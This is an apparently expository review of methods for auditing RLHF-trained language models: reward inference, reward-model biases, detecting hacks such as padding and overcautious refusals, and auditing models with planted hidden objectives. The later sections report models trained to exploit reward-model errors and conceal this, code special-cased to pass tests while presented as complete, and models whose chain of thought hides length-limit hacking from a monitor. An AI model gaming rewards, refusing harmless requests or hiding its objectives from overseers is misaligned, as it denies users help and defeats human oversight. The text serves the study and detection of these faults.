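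$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)\,]\big)$$

Here $U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well a listener could work out the speaker's real opinion, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ measures how favourable an opinion the listener would infer. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the remark conveys the impression the speaker wants to make. The parameter $\phi$ describes that impression on a scale from kind (0) to informative (1). The weights $\omega$ show how much each goal matters, and $\alpha$ shows how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. People who want to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing", which hints at their real opinion but lets the listener infer a better one.

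The fitted parameters predicted new responses with half the squared error of randomly chosen parameters, though random parameters are a weak baseline. The fitted parameters also changed sensibly with the prompt. Claude, Gemini and GPT models had a higher $\phi$ when told to be informative and a lower one when told to make someone feel good. Both changes were larger than in people given similar goals. Without any such instruction, a small reasoning budget raised $\phi$ by about 0.23.

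Before looking at the results, the team proposed that a flatterer would have a low $\phi$, a high $\omega_{\text{pre}}$ and low values of the other two weights. Models prompted to make someone feel good fitted this pattern. The team has not yet tested models trained to flatter, so we don't know whether the method would detect unprompted flattery.

The researchers also trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two feedback datasets with both DPO and PPO, and fitted the parameters at regular intervals. The parameters changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ than Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which emphasises being helpful and harmless. But the starting model mattered more, and Qwen kept a higher $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ than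 Llama with either dataset. An auditor who fitted these weights only to the finished models could easily attribute to the feedback a difference that existed before training.

In the PPO runs, $\phi$ ended near 0.7 for both models and both datasets. With DPO, which learns directly from each dataset's comparisons, $\phi$ came close to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The PPO values could be similar because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, and the datasets changed only the prompts and example answers. Training the same two models with PPO on a quite different reward model would test this, because $\phi$ should then settle at another value.

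## Whether the fault lies in the labels, the reward model or the policy

Suppose an inferred reward suggests that training taught a chat model to withhold useful information from some users. The developers need to know the cause before they can fix it. If the labels were bad, the fix is to collect new comparisons. If the labels were good but the reward model learned the wrong thing from them, the fix is to replace the reward model. If the reward was sound but the policy failed to learn it, the fix is a different training run. The inferred reward can look the same in all three cases, so the developers need other evidence to tell them apart.

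### Honest labels that mislead

Labels can mislead a reward model even if every labeller answers honestly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

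Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ to a labeller with hidden context $z$, such as their family's income. The reward model learns only from how often labellers prefer one answer to another:

$$p(a,b)=P_z\big(u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, called the *Borda count* after a voting rule. The best-fitting scores predict each answer's actual number of wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

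The table applies this to three answers the assistant could give, with invented values.

| Answer | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application deadlines | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Essay tips | 2 | 7 | 3.0 | 50% | 0 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 16 | 4.0 | 20% | −0.97 |

The fitted scores reverse the ranking by average value, because a comparison records which answer a student prefers but not by how much. If the grant were worth 8 to low-income students instead of 16, no comparison would change, but the grant would have the lowest average value (2.4). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

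The Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of labellers rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the other 40% rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C and D, so its average win rate is 80% and the reward model scores it above A. If the labellers had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

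Hidden context does less harm when it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer independently, because the Borda count then generally gives the same ranking as average value. Average value is also not always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences would help the low-income students in this example, but could be dangerous if a small group had extreme preferences of another kind. The reversal is a fault only if the developers intended something other than the Borda ranking.

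### Testing the labels

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and variance $\sigma^2(a)$, as Mazeika and colleagues did for the choices of language models. The test statistic is the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain:

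$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction a labeller had followed. A second version replaced the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of values.

| Training data | $r^2$, normal | $r^2$, fixed values |
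|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect the mixture, but neither gives an absolute threshold, since a score of 0.53 comes from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer should therefore compare subsets of the data using the same version. Carelessness also lowers $r^2$, because random errors count as hidden context. Asking labellers to repeat some comparisons would help to separate carelessness from different values, because labellers with different values disagree with one another, but careless labellers also contradict their own earlier answers.

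Siththaranjan and colleagues scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. Using the fixed-values version and judging each answer by the bottom of its distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness was about 2 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

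*Diverging Preferences* (2024) also trains reward models that output distributions, and tests whether they can identify individual answers on which labellers disagree. If a dataset records who gave each label and under what instructions, a simpler test is to group the labels that way, fit a separate reward model to each group and see where the rankings differ.

### A reward that predicts well but trains badly

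Sound labels can still produce a bad reward model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is the probability that an output is acceptable, $s$ is a feature that raises the reward without making the output more acceptable, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the true part. His example has three possible outputs and $\alpha=0.6$.

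| Output | Base probability | $q$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the base policy's outputs, this reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability and correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different outputs. But the worst output has the highest reward, and training makes that output more common. The next table shows the optimal policy for different strengths of the KL penalty $\beta$. Gans gives the acceptance rates in the first and last rows, and the others follow from the formula for the optimal policy.

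| $\beta$ | Share of output 3 | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2% | 74.3% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82.4% |
| 0.03 | 7% | 86.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 78.4% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 55.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 40% |

The same reward model that improves the policy under a moderate penalty ruins it under a very weak one. Testing the reward model on the base policy's outputs would miss the problem, because the base policy so rarely produces output 3. A better test is to have people judge pairs of outputs from the *trained* policy. At $\beta=0.005$, almost every pair of different outputs consists of outputs 1 and 3, and the reward model ranks every such pair in the wrong order.

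Another test is to rephrase solutions without changing their reasoning and see whether the reward falls. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies this test to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. When the researchers trained a policy against one such model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. In the rephrasing test, training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on style. The paper attributes the rest to content, but with so few correct answers, that content was probably not good reasoning.

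### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model, and some of its faults may predate its training on labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Reward models with similar training objectives gave very different scores. The scores also depended on how the question was framed, were too high for common tokens, and in some cases showed biases about particular identity groups.

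*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) traces some of these differences to the language models that the reward models were built on, which came from either the Llama or the Gemma family. One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on each. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". Across 54 prompts, Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based ones tended to favour words about relationships. The pretrained language models' probabilities for these words differ in the same way.

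Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both. Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers, so the effect on longer text is less certain.

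A developer can train reward models from two different language models on the same labels and check which pairs they rank differently. The labels cannot explain these disagreements, because both reward models learned from them. If both favour the same bad answer, the labels are the more likely cause, although the two language models may also share a bias from similar pretraining text.

Auditors need the same check, because they often build the inferred reward on a language model too. A preference for "Freedom" might come from the auditor's choice of Llama as the base model. Refitting the reward on Gemma would show whether the result depends on that choice.

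Differences between reward models affect the policies trained on them. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against three open reward models and summarised in short phrases what each policy had learned. One policy had mostly learned to improve its content, for example by being more accurate and less repetitive. Only one of the three had learned to validate users' feelings. The data and algorithm were the same each time, so the reward models are the likely source of these differences.

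### Testing the policy

A developer who has the training reward can test whether the policy learned it. The developer takes many pairs of answers, each pair from one prompt, and plots the difference in log ratio against the difference in training reward. If training reached its optimum, every point lies on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$, by the log-ratio identity. Pairs far from the line show where the policy learned something other than the training reward.

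In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to look inside a model and compare what it had learned with the training reward. They used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to write positive text. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then recorded activity in the five layers whose parameters had changed most and used sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to express that activity as a combination of a few features.

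To estimate the reward inside the model, they compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They counted the distance between the model's activity for "great" and its activity for "okay" as positive feedback, and the distance between "awful" and "okay" as negative feedback. They then trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the activity, and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

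| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Correct sign, positive words | Correct sign, negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

Marks and colleagues describe the Pythia-160M correlation as high, but a tau of 0.093 means the two rankings are almost unrelated. This tau is also hard to reconcile with the other columns. If half the words were positive, a probe that got this many signs right would have a tau of about 0.3 to 0.4, even if it ranked the words within each group at random. The tau and the other figures may have been calculated from different words.

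In a second experiment, the team trained models with DPO to be either helpful and harmless or deliberately toxic. Probes then classified the feedback as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy. This shows that the network's activity differs between toxic and harmless text, but the same is probably true of a model that never received the feedback. Running the same probes on the base models would show how much of the accuracy was due to training.

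A more basic limitation is that the distance between "great" and "okay" measures how differently the network processes the two words, and the researchers supplied the plus or minus sign themselves. A model trained to write *negative* reviews could give similar distances, so the low correlations do not show that the policies failed to learn the reward. However, the probe was less accurate for words the trained model rarely wrote, which does suggest such a failure, because a policy gets little feedback on those words.

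### Why log ratios generalise worse

The log ratio needs no probe, but it has faults of its own. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare it with an explicit reward model, which computes the reward with a linear layer on top of the network's hidden state. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same comparisons, with the same loss. The log ratio usually ranked new answers from the same dataset less accurately, whether or not the researchers had paraphrased or translated them. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, it did as well or better.

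Razin and colleagues disprove one suggested explanation, that a log-ratio reward is harder to learn because raising the reward of a correct answer also means learning to write it. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, a policy can score every correct answer 0.1 above every incorrect one while becoming at most 2.7 times as likely to produce a correct answer. If the original chance was one in a million, the policy will still almost never answer correctly. They confirmed this with puzzles that ask for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, the log ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although the model produced no correct routes. An auditor should therefore not take a sensible log-ratio reward as evidence of good behaviour.

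Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that log ratios depend more than explicit rewards do on the particular tokens in an answer. In an explicit reward model, two paraphrases with similar hidden states get similar rewards, so training on one also changes the reward for the other. A language model has a separate set of output weights for each token. Suppose its possible answers to a question are "Yes" (40%), "Yep" (10%) and "No" (50%), and training raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probabilities become 79%, 7% and 13%. "Yep" becomes less likely, and its log ratio is 1 below that of "Yes", although the two answers mean the same thing.

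An auditor could mistake this for a wording preference in the training reward. If the auditor can group equivalent answers, adding their probabilities before taking the log ratio removes the problem. Here "Yes" and "Yep" together rise from 50% to 87%.

Rare tokens cause a different problem. When Christian and colleagues calculated log ratios between two language models, some of the largest belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. When they compared Llama with Gemma on the "greatest thing ever" question, the weighted score put "Freedom" at the top and "Love" second from the bottom. However, weighting can hide changes that matter. The dangerous answer in the earlier example, which rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, scores only 0.001 despite its large log ratio, while a harmless answer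 that rises from 40% to 50% scores 0.10.

### Comparing all three on the same outputs

A developer can combine these tests by collecting pairs of outputs and having careful reviewers decide which output in each pair better serves the intended objective. The pairs should include outputs from the trained policy and cases where a fault would matter, such as questions from low-income students. The developer then checks whether the training reward and the inferred reward each score the better output higher.

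| Training reward | Inferred reward | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No fault in these cases | Test harder cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | The training reward is misspecified and the policy learned it | See which output the original labellers preferred |
| Right | Wrong | The policy learned something else, or the inference failed | See whether training made the worse output more common |
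| Wrong | Right | The policy did not learn the fault, or the inference missed it | See whether training made the worse output more common |

If both rewards are wrong and the labellers also preferred the worse output, the fault is in the labels. If the labellers preferred the better output, the fault is in the reward model. If their preferences differ by a factor such as income or instructions, hidden context is the likely cause.

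A single pair is weak evidence, since both rewards could be wrong on it by chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs the training reward gets 200 wrong and the inferred reward gets 250 wrong. Unrelated mistakes would overlap on about 50 pairs, so an overlap of 160 would be strong evidence of a connection. Some of that overlap might be due to pairs that are difficult for any reward model. To allow for this, the developer can infer a reward in the same way from a model trained on a different reward. If this second inferred reward repeats 60 of the 200 mistakes, difficulty could account for about 60 of the 160.

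The reward that Joselowitz and colleagues inferred from their 410M model would fail this test because it reproduced so few of the training reward's mistakes.

When only the inferred reward is wrong, comparing the trained model's behaviour with the base model's can help to show whether the fault lies in the policy or the inference. If the trained model gives the worse output more often than the base model did, the policy has changed for the worse. If not, the inference is more likely to be at fault, and the auditor should refit the reward using a different language model or more samples.

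### What an outsider can conclude

Someone without the training reward can still compare the inferred reward with the reviewers' judgements. If the inferred reward is higher for the outputs that reviewers judged worse, and the trained model produces those outputs more often than the base model does, then training made the model worse in those cases. That is enough to justify warning users or asking the developer about it, but it doesn't show whether the labels, the reward model or the policy was responsible.

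Comparing several released models can help locate the fault. If models from different families share a fault after training on the same public preference data, the labels are a likely cause. If models from the same family share it despite training on different preference data, pretraining is more likely. Pretraining could introduce the fault through the reward model as well as the policy, since developers may build both from the same family. Released models tend to differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons rarely isolate a single cause.

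An outsider can also score the test pairs with public reward models. If one of these models makes the same unusual mistakes as the inferred reward, the developer may have used it or something similar. A shared dataset or language model could also explain the match. Without the base model, an outsider can show that the released model behaves badly but not that RLHF caused the behavior.

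## Whether reward inference can find a hack that nobody described

A developer who suspects that a model gives low-income students worse answers can write questions from such students and check which answers the training reward favours. A fault that nobody has thought of is much harder to test for. An inferred reward should help, because it scores every output, including kinds that no one has considered. But it returns only a number, and an auditor needs a description of the fault, such as "this model pads its answers with caveats".

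Beigi and colleagues designed IR³ (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification), which infers a reward, splits each score into contributions from readable features, flags the features connected with known hacks, and retrains the model without them.

### Picking out the trained model's answer

For each prompt $x$, Beigi and colleagues sample one answer from the RLHF-trained model and $K$ answers from the base model. They then train a network $R$ to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that the network gives to answer $y_i$ is

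$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

They call this step contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. To see what a perfect network would learn, suppose $y_i$ came from the trained model and the others from the base model. The probability of drawing this set of answers is

$$\pi(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)=\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\prod_{j}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)$$

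The product on the right covers every answer in the set, so it is the same whichever answer came from the trained model and cancels in Bayes' theorem. The chance that $y_i$ is the trained model's answer is therefore its probability ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. If one of five answers is four times as likely under the trained model as under the base model, and each of the other four has the same probability under both models, the chance that the first came from the trained model is $4/(4+1+1+1+1)$, or one half.

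The network matches these chances exactly when $R(x,y)$ equals $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So it estimates the familiar log ratio, without the factor $\beta$, from samples alone.

With $K=1$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss that Bou and colleagues used. Beigi and colleagues chose $K=4$, but the extra base answers raised the rank correlation with the training reward only from 0.86 to 0.89. The size of the network made more difference. Their network has 98 million parameters, and a version with 24 million reached a correlation of only 0.78. Unlike Bou and colleagues' reward, the network takes the prompt as well as the answer as input.

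### How closely the inferred rewards matched

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against each of five public reward models and compared each inferred reward with the reward model used in training. This comparison is a better test than accuracy on human labels. The table reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Training reward | Rank correlation | Pairwise agreement | Overlap of top tenths | Retrained model's win rate |
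|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5 ± 2.2% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2 ± 1.9% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8 ± 2.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9 ± 2.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8 ± 2.5% |

The fourth column gives the overlap between the answers that each reward places in its top tenth. This overlap matters most for finding hacks, since a hack is by definition an answer with a high reward. It is surprisingly high, because the top tenths of two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9 would overlap by only about 69%. The network may be better at judging high-scoring answers than other answers, but the mix of test answers could also explain the overlap. If a tenth of them came from the trained model and the rest from the base model, both rewards might put mostly the trained model's answers on top,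 even if they rank those answers differently.

Beigi and colleagues do not say whether they ranked the answers to each prompt separately when they computed the correlations. If they did not, the correlations would include arbitrary offsets from the prompt constant.

For the last column, they trained the base model again using the inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the audited model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no overall preference, and only the ArmoRM result is clearly below that. On average, the retrained models achieved about 94% of the audited models' improvement in training reward (rising from 2.15 to 4.41, compared with 4.55 for the audited models). They matched the audited models' probabilities less closely, since retraining reduced the KL divergence from the audited model only by about half, from 0.046 to 0.024.

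DPO achieved a win rate of 49.6%, slightly better than the inferred reward, when Beigi and colleagues gave it the audited model's answers as the preferred ones. As they acknowledge, copying the model's behaviour therefore does not require a separate reward network. The advantage of having one is that an auditor can examine its parts. These comparisons do not measure whether the retrained models pad their answers or refuse harmless requests as often as the originals.

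### Splitting the score into features

The network's last step is linear. It multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite $h$ as a sum of a few features, each with a direction $d_i$ and an activity $f_i$. The score then splits in the same way:

$$R(x,y)\approx\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+c,\qquad \omega_i=w^\top d_i$$

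Suppose a model refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the inferred reward scores the refusal at 2.1. That score might be the sum of 1.4 for a stock refusal phrase, 0.9 for mentioning safety, and −0.2 for ignoring the question. Training penalizes the autoencoder for errors in the reward as well as errors in $h$, so it tends to keep the features that affect the score.

To find the features responsible for hacking, Beigi and colleagues need answers that someone has already labelled as hacks. They compute an index for each feature by averaging its contribution to the reward over these answers, subtracting its average over ordinary text, and dividing by its standard deviation on ordinary text. They flag features that raise the reward of hacked answers and have an index above 2. For example, a feature for restating the question might contribute an average of 0.2 on ordinary text,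 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5 on hacked answers. Its index is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for giving useful detail might contribute an average of 1.0 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 1.1 on hacked answers. Its index is only 0.25, so the method doesn't flag it, even though it adds more to the reward.

This threshold is stricter than it looks, because it compares an average over many hacked answers with the spread of single answers. If a feature's average contribution rises by half a standard deviation across 100 hacked answers, the increase is five standard errors, far too large to be chance, but the feature's index is only 0.5. A hack that relies a little on many features could therefore go unflagged. In an appendix, Beigi and colleagues describe a permutation test that would catch such features, and define the final set by that test instead of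 the threshold, so it is unclear which rule produced their results.

They found 22 features for excessive length, in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. They found 19 for excessive caution, in three groups: stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. GPT-4o named each feature based on the passages that activated it most. These passages came from the hacked answers, which makes the names less reliable. A feature that is active in any thorough explanation would look like padding if its example passages came only from padded answers.

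Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns "without being told what to look for", but it needs about 100 to 500 labelled hacks of each kind, and collecting them requires knowing what the hack looks like. They acknowledge that this restricts the method's use on hacks that nobody anticipated. The method can still add detail about a known problem. For example, a developer who knows only that answers are too long can learn which habits make them long.

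### Detecting and repairing known hacks

The total contribution of the flagged features also serves as a hack detector. The table compares its AUC with those of two alternatives.

| Kind of hack | Training reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising an artificial reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

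The flagged features had an advantage over the two alternatives because they were chosen using labelled hacks, while the alternatives used no labels. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same few hundred examples. If the classifier did as well, the detector's success would not depend on having inferred a reward.

An AUC of 0.88 also leaves many false alarms when hacks are rare. If the scores of hacks and ordinary answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an auditor who wrongly flags 10% of ordinary answers will catch about 65% of the hacks. If one answer in twenty is a hack, only about a quarter of the flagged answers will be hacks.

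The repairs are stronger evidence that the flagged features matter. In one version, Beigi and colleagues subtracted the flagged contributions from the rest of the inferred reward and trained the audited model further on the result. The model then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and 91.2% of harmful requests, up slightly from 89.8%. The best existing method they tried reduced refusals of harmless requests only to 14.5%. Stock refusal phrases and appeals to safety are also common in proper refusals, so a crude penalty on them would probably have made the model less safe.

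A version that needs less compute replaces further reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. It samples 16 answers to each prompt from the audited model and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest repaired score. This works because even a model that hacks often gives some answers without the hack. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell to 11.5%.

Three claims in the abstract are stronger than the tables support. The correlation of 0.89 is the highest of the five, not a typical value. The abstract also claims over 90% precision in identifying hacking features, but the tables report no such figure. The closest measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over different shares of hacks caught and ranges from 0.78 to 0.84. The abstract also claims that the repairs keep capabilities within 3% of the original, but the tables give benchmark scores only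 for the models retrained on the full inferred reward, not for the repaired models.

### Every change in training affects the score

In these experiments, RLHF was the only difference between the two models. An auditor of a released model usually compares versions that differ in several ways, and the network will use any difference between their answers, whether or not RLHF caused it.

Large harmless changes can also hide small harmful ones. Suppose 99% of the trained model's answers begin with "Certainly!", compared with 1% of the base model's. That word alone identifies the trained model's answer in 98% of pairs. Suppose training also raised the rate of overconfident medical claims from 5% to 10%. The log ratio is 4.6 for the opening word and 0.7 for the medical claims. With unlimited data the network would learn both, but in a limited sample, learning the change in medical claims reduces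 the loss so little that the network might miss it.

An auditor with no labelled hacks could still rank features by how much they raise the scores of the trained model's answers and read the list from the top. In this example, the greeting would come first, and the auditor would have to recognise the medical claims further down as a fault. Beigi and colleagues did not test the method this way. To test whether an auditor can recognise an unknown fault, researchers need models whose faults they know but the auditor does not.

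### Hidden objectives that researchers planted

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic set up such a test as a game. They trained a model to exploit systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated it, according to Anthropic's later post releasing an open version of the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective.

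Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Because it often fixated on an early guess, the paper also tested combining the findings of many agents run in parallel, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs succeeded independently, just four would give a 43% chance of at least one success. The agents may therefore have tended to fail together, or the right answer may have been hard to recognise among the wrong ones.

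Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. Most outside auditors don't have the training data. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate may be higher than it would be on a new model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours in four versions each, one for every combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it. Two of the behaviours are close to reward hacking. One is writing code that works only for the given test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. The other is leaving loopholes in the reward functions that the model writes for users.

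An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It listed ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
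| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques helped no more than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made the agent's results worse because the models often produced false confessions, which the agent investigated instead of the real faults.

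Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. In the models that wrote code only for the test cases, the autoencoders detected features for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of requesting the kind of program that would have exposed the behaviour. An auditor reading IR³'s list of features could make the same mistake. The autoencoders helped more with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. They raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, though it succeeded in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

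The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Models trained on documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on examples of it. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of these tools infers a reward, so AuditBench does not show how well reward inference would do. It could be used to test this, since the models and their common starting point are public. An auditor could fit a score to the difference between one of the 56 models and the original Llama, then give the agent the highest-scoring answers. The log ratio between the two models would reflect the planted behaviour and the training against confessions, although there is no training reward to recover because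 Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models on text rather than by reinforcement learning. The benchmark would also need some models without a planted fault, because an agent that must always name ten suspected faults cannot report that it found nothing.

### Looking for what other models lack

Reward inference compares a model with its own earlier version. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) instead compare it with a panel of other models, which helps when the developer has not published the base model. They train one sparse autoencoder on the activity of four models together and fit a linear map from its features to the activity of the model under audit. Any activity the map cannot reproduce is likely to be peculiar to that model, and a second autoencoder splits it into features.

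They tested the method by planting three objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: advertising an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were in answers that showed the objective than in ordinary ones. In all six runs, three for each model, the top feature matched the planted objective. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on Mistral without the panel, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average.

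However, Wu and Che obtained the ranking with prompts that they already knew would trigger the objective. The models pursued it in 100% of their answers to these prompts, so anyone who read a few would have noticed the behaviour. Like IR³, the method locates the mechanism behind a behaviour that the auditor can already produce. This is still useful, because suppressing the top six features while the model was writing removed the planted behaviour, although Wu and Che warn that suppression can make answers generic.

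Which features count as unusual also depends on the panel. If all four models pad their answers, padding will be among the shared features and will not appear in the remainder. This is a serious problem for finding reward hacks, because models trained on similar human preferences may well share them. Comparing a model with its own base version avoids this problem.

### Describing a reward in words

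An auditor inside the company that trained the model has a more direct option, because the training program in reinforcement learning scores every output and the developer can save these scores. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) have a language model read a sample of scored outputs and describe what the reward favours.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Yan and Hewitt aim to improve monitoring in which a second model reads this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They tested how well such monitoring works when the reward is wrong by giving three models stated tasks and rewarding them for something else.

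| Task | Stated intent | What the reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging two answers | Judge fairly | Preferring the answer by Gemini to the one by Claude |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing some of the tests but not all |

After training, the models hacked the reward in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, for example, the models reasoned about how to stay within the length limit and then wrote answers that could be three times too long. A model's account of what it is doing therefore doesn't always show what training rewarded.

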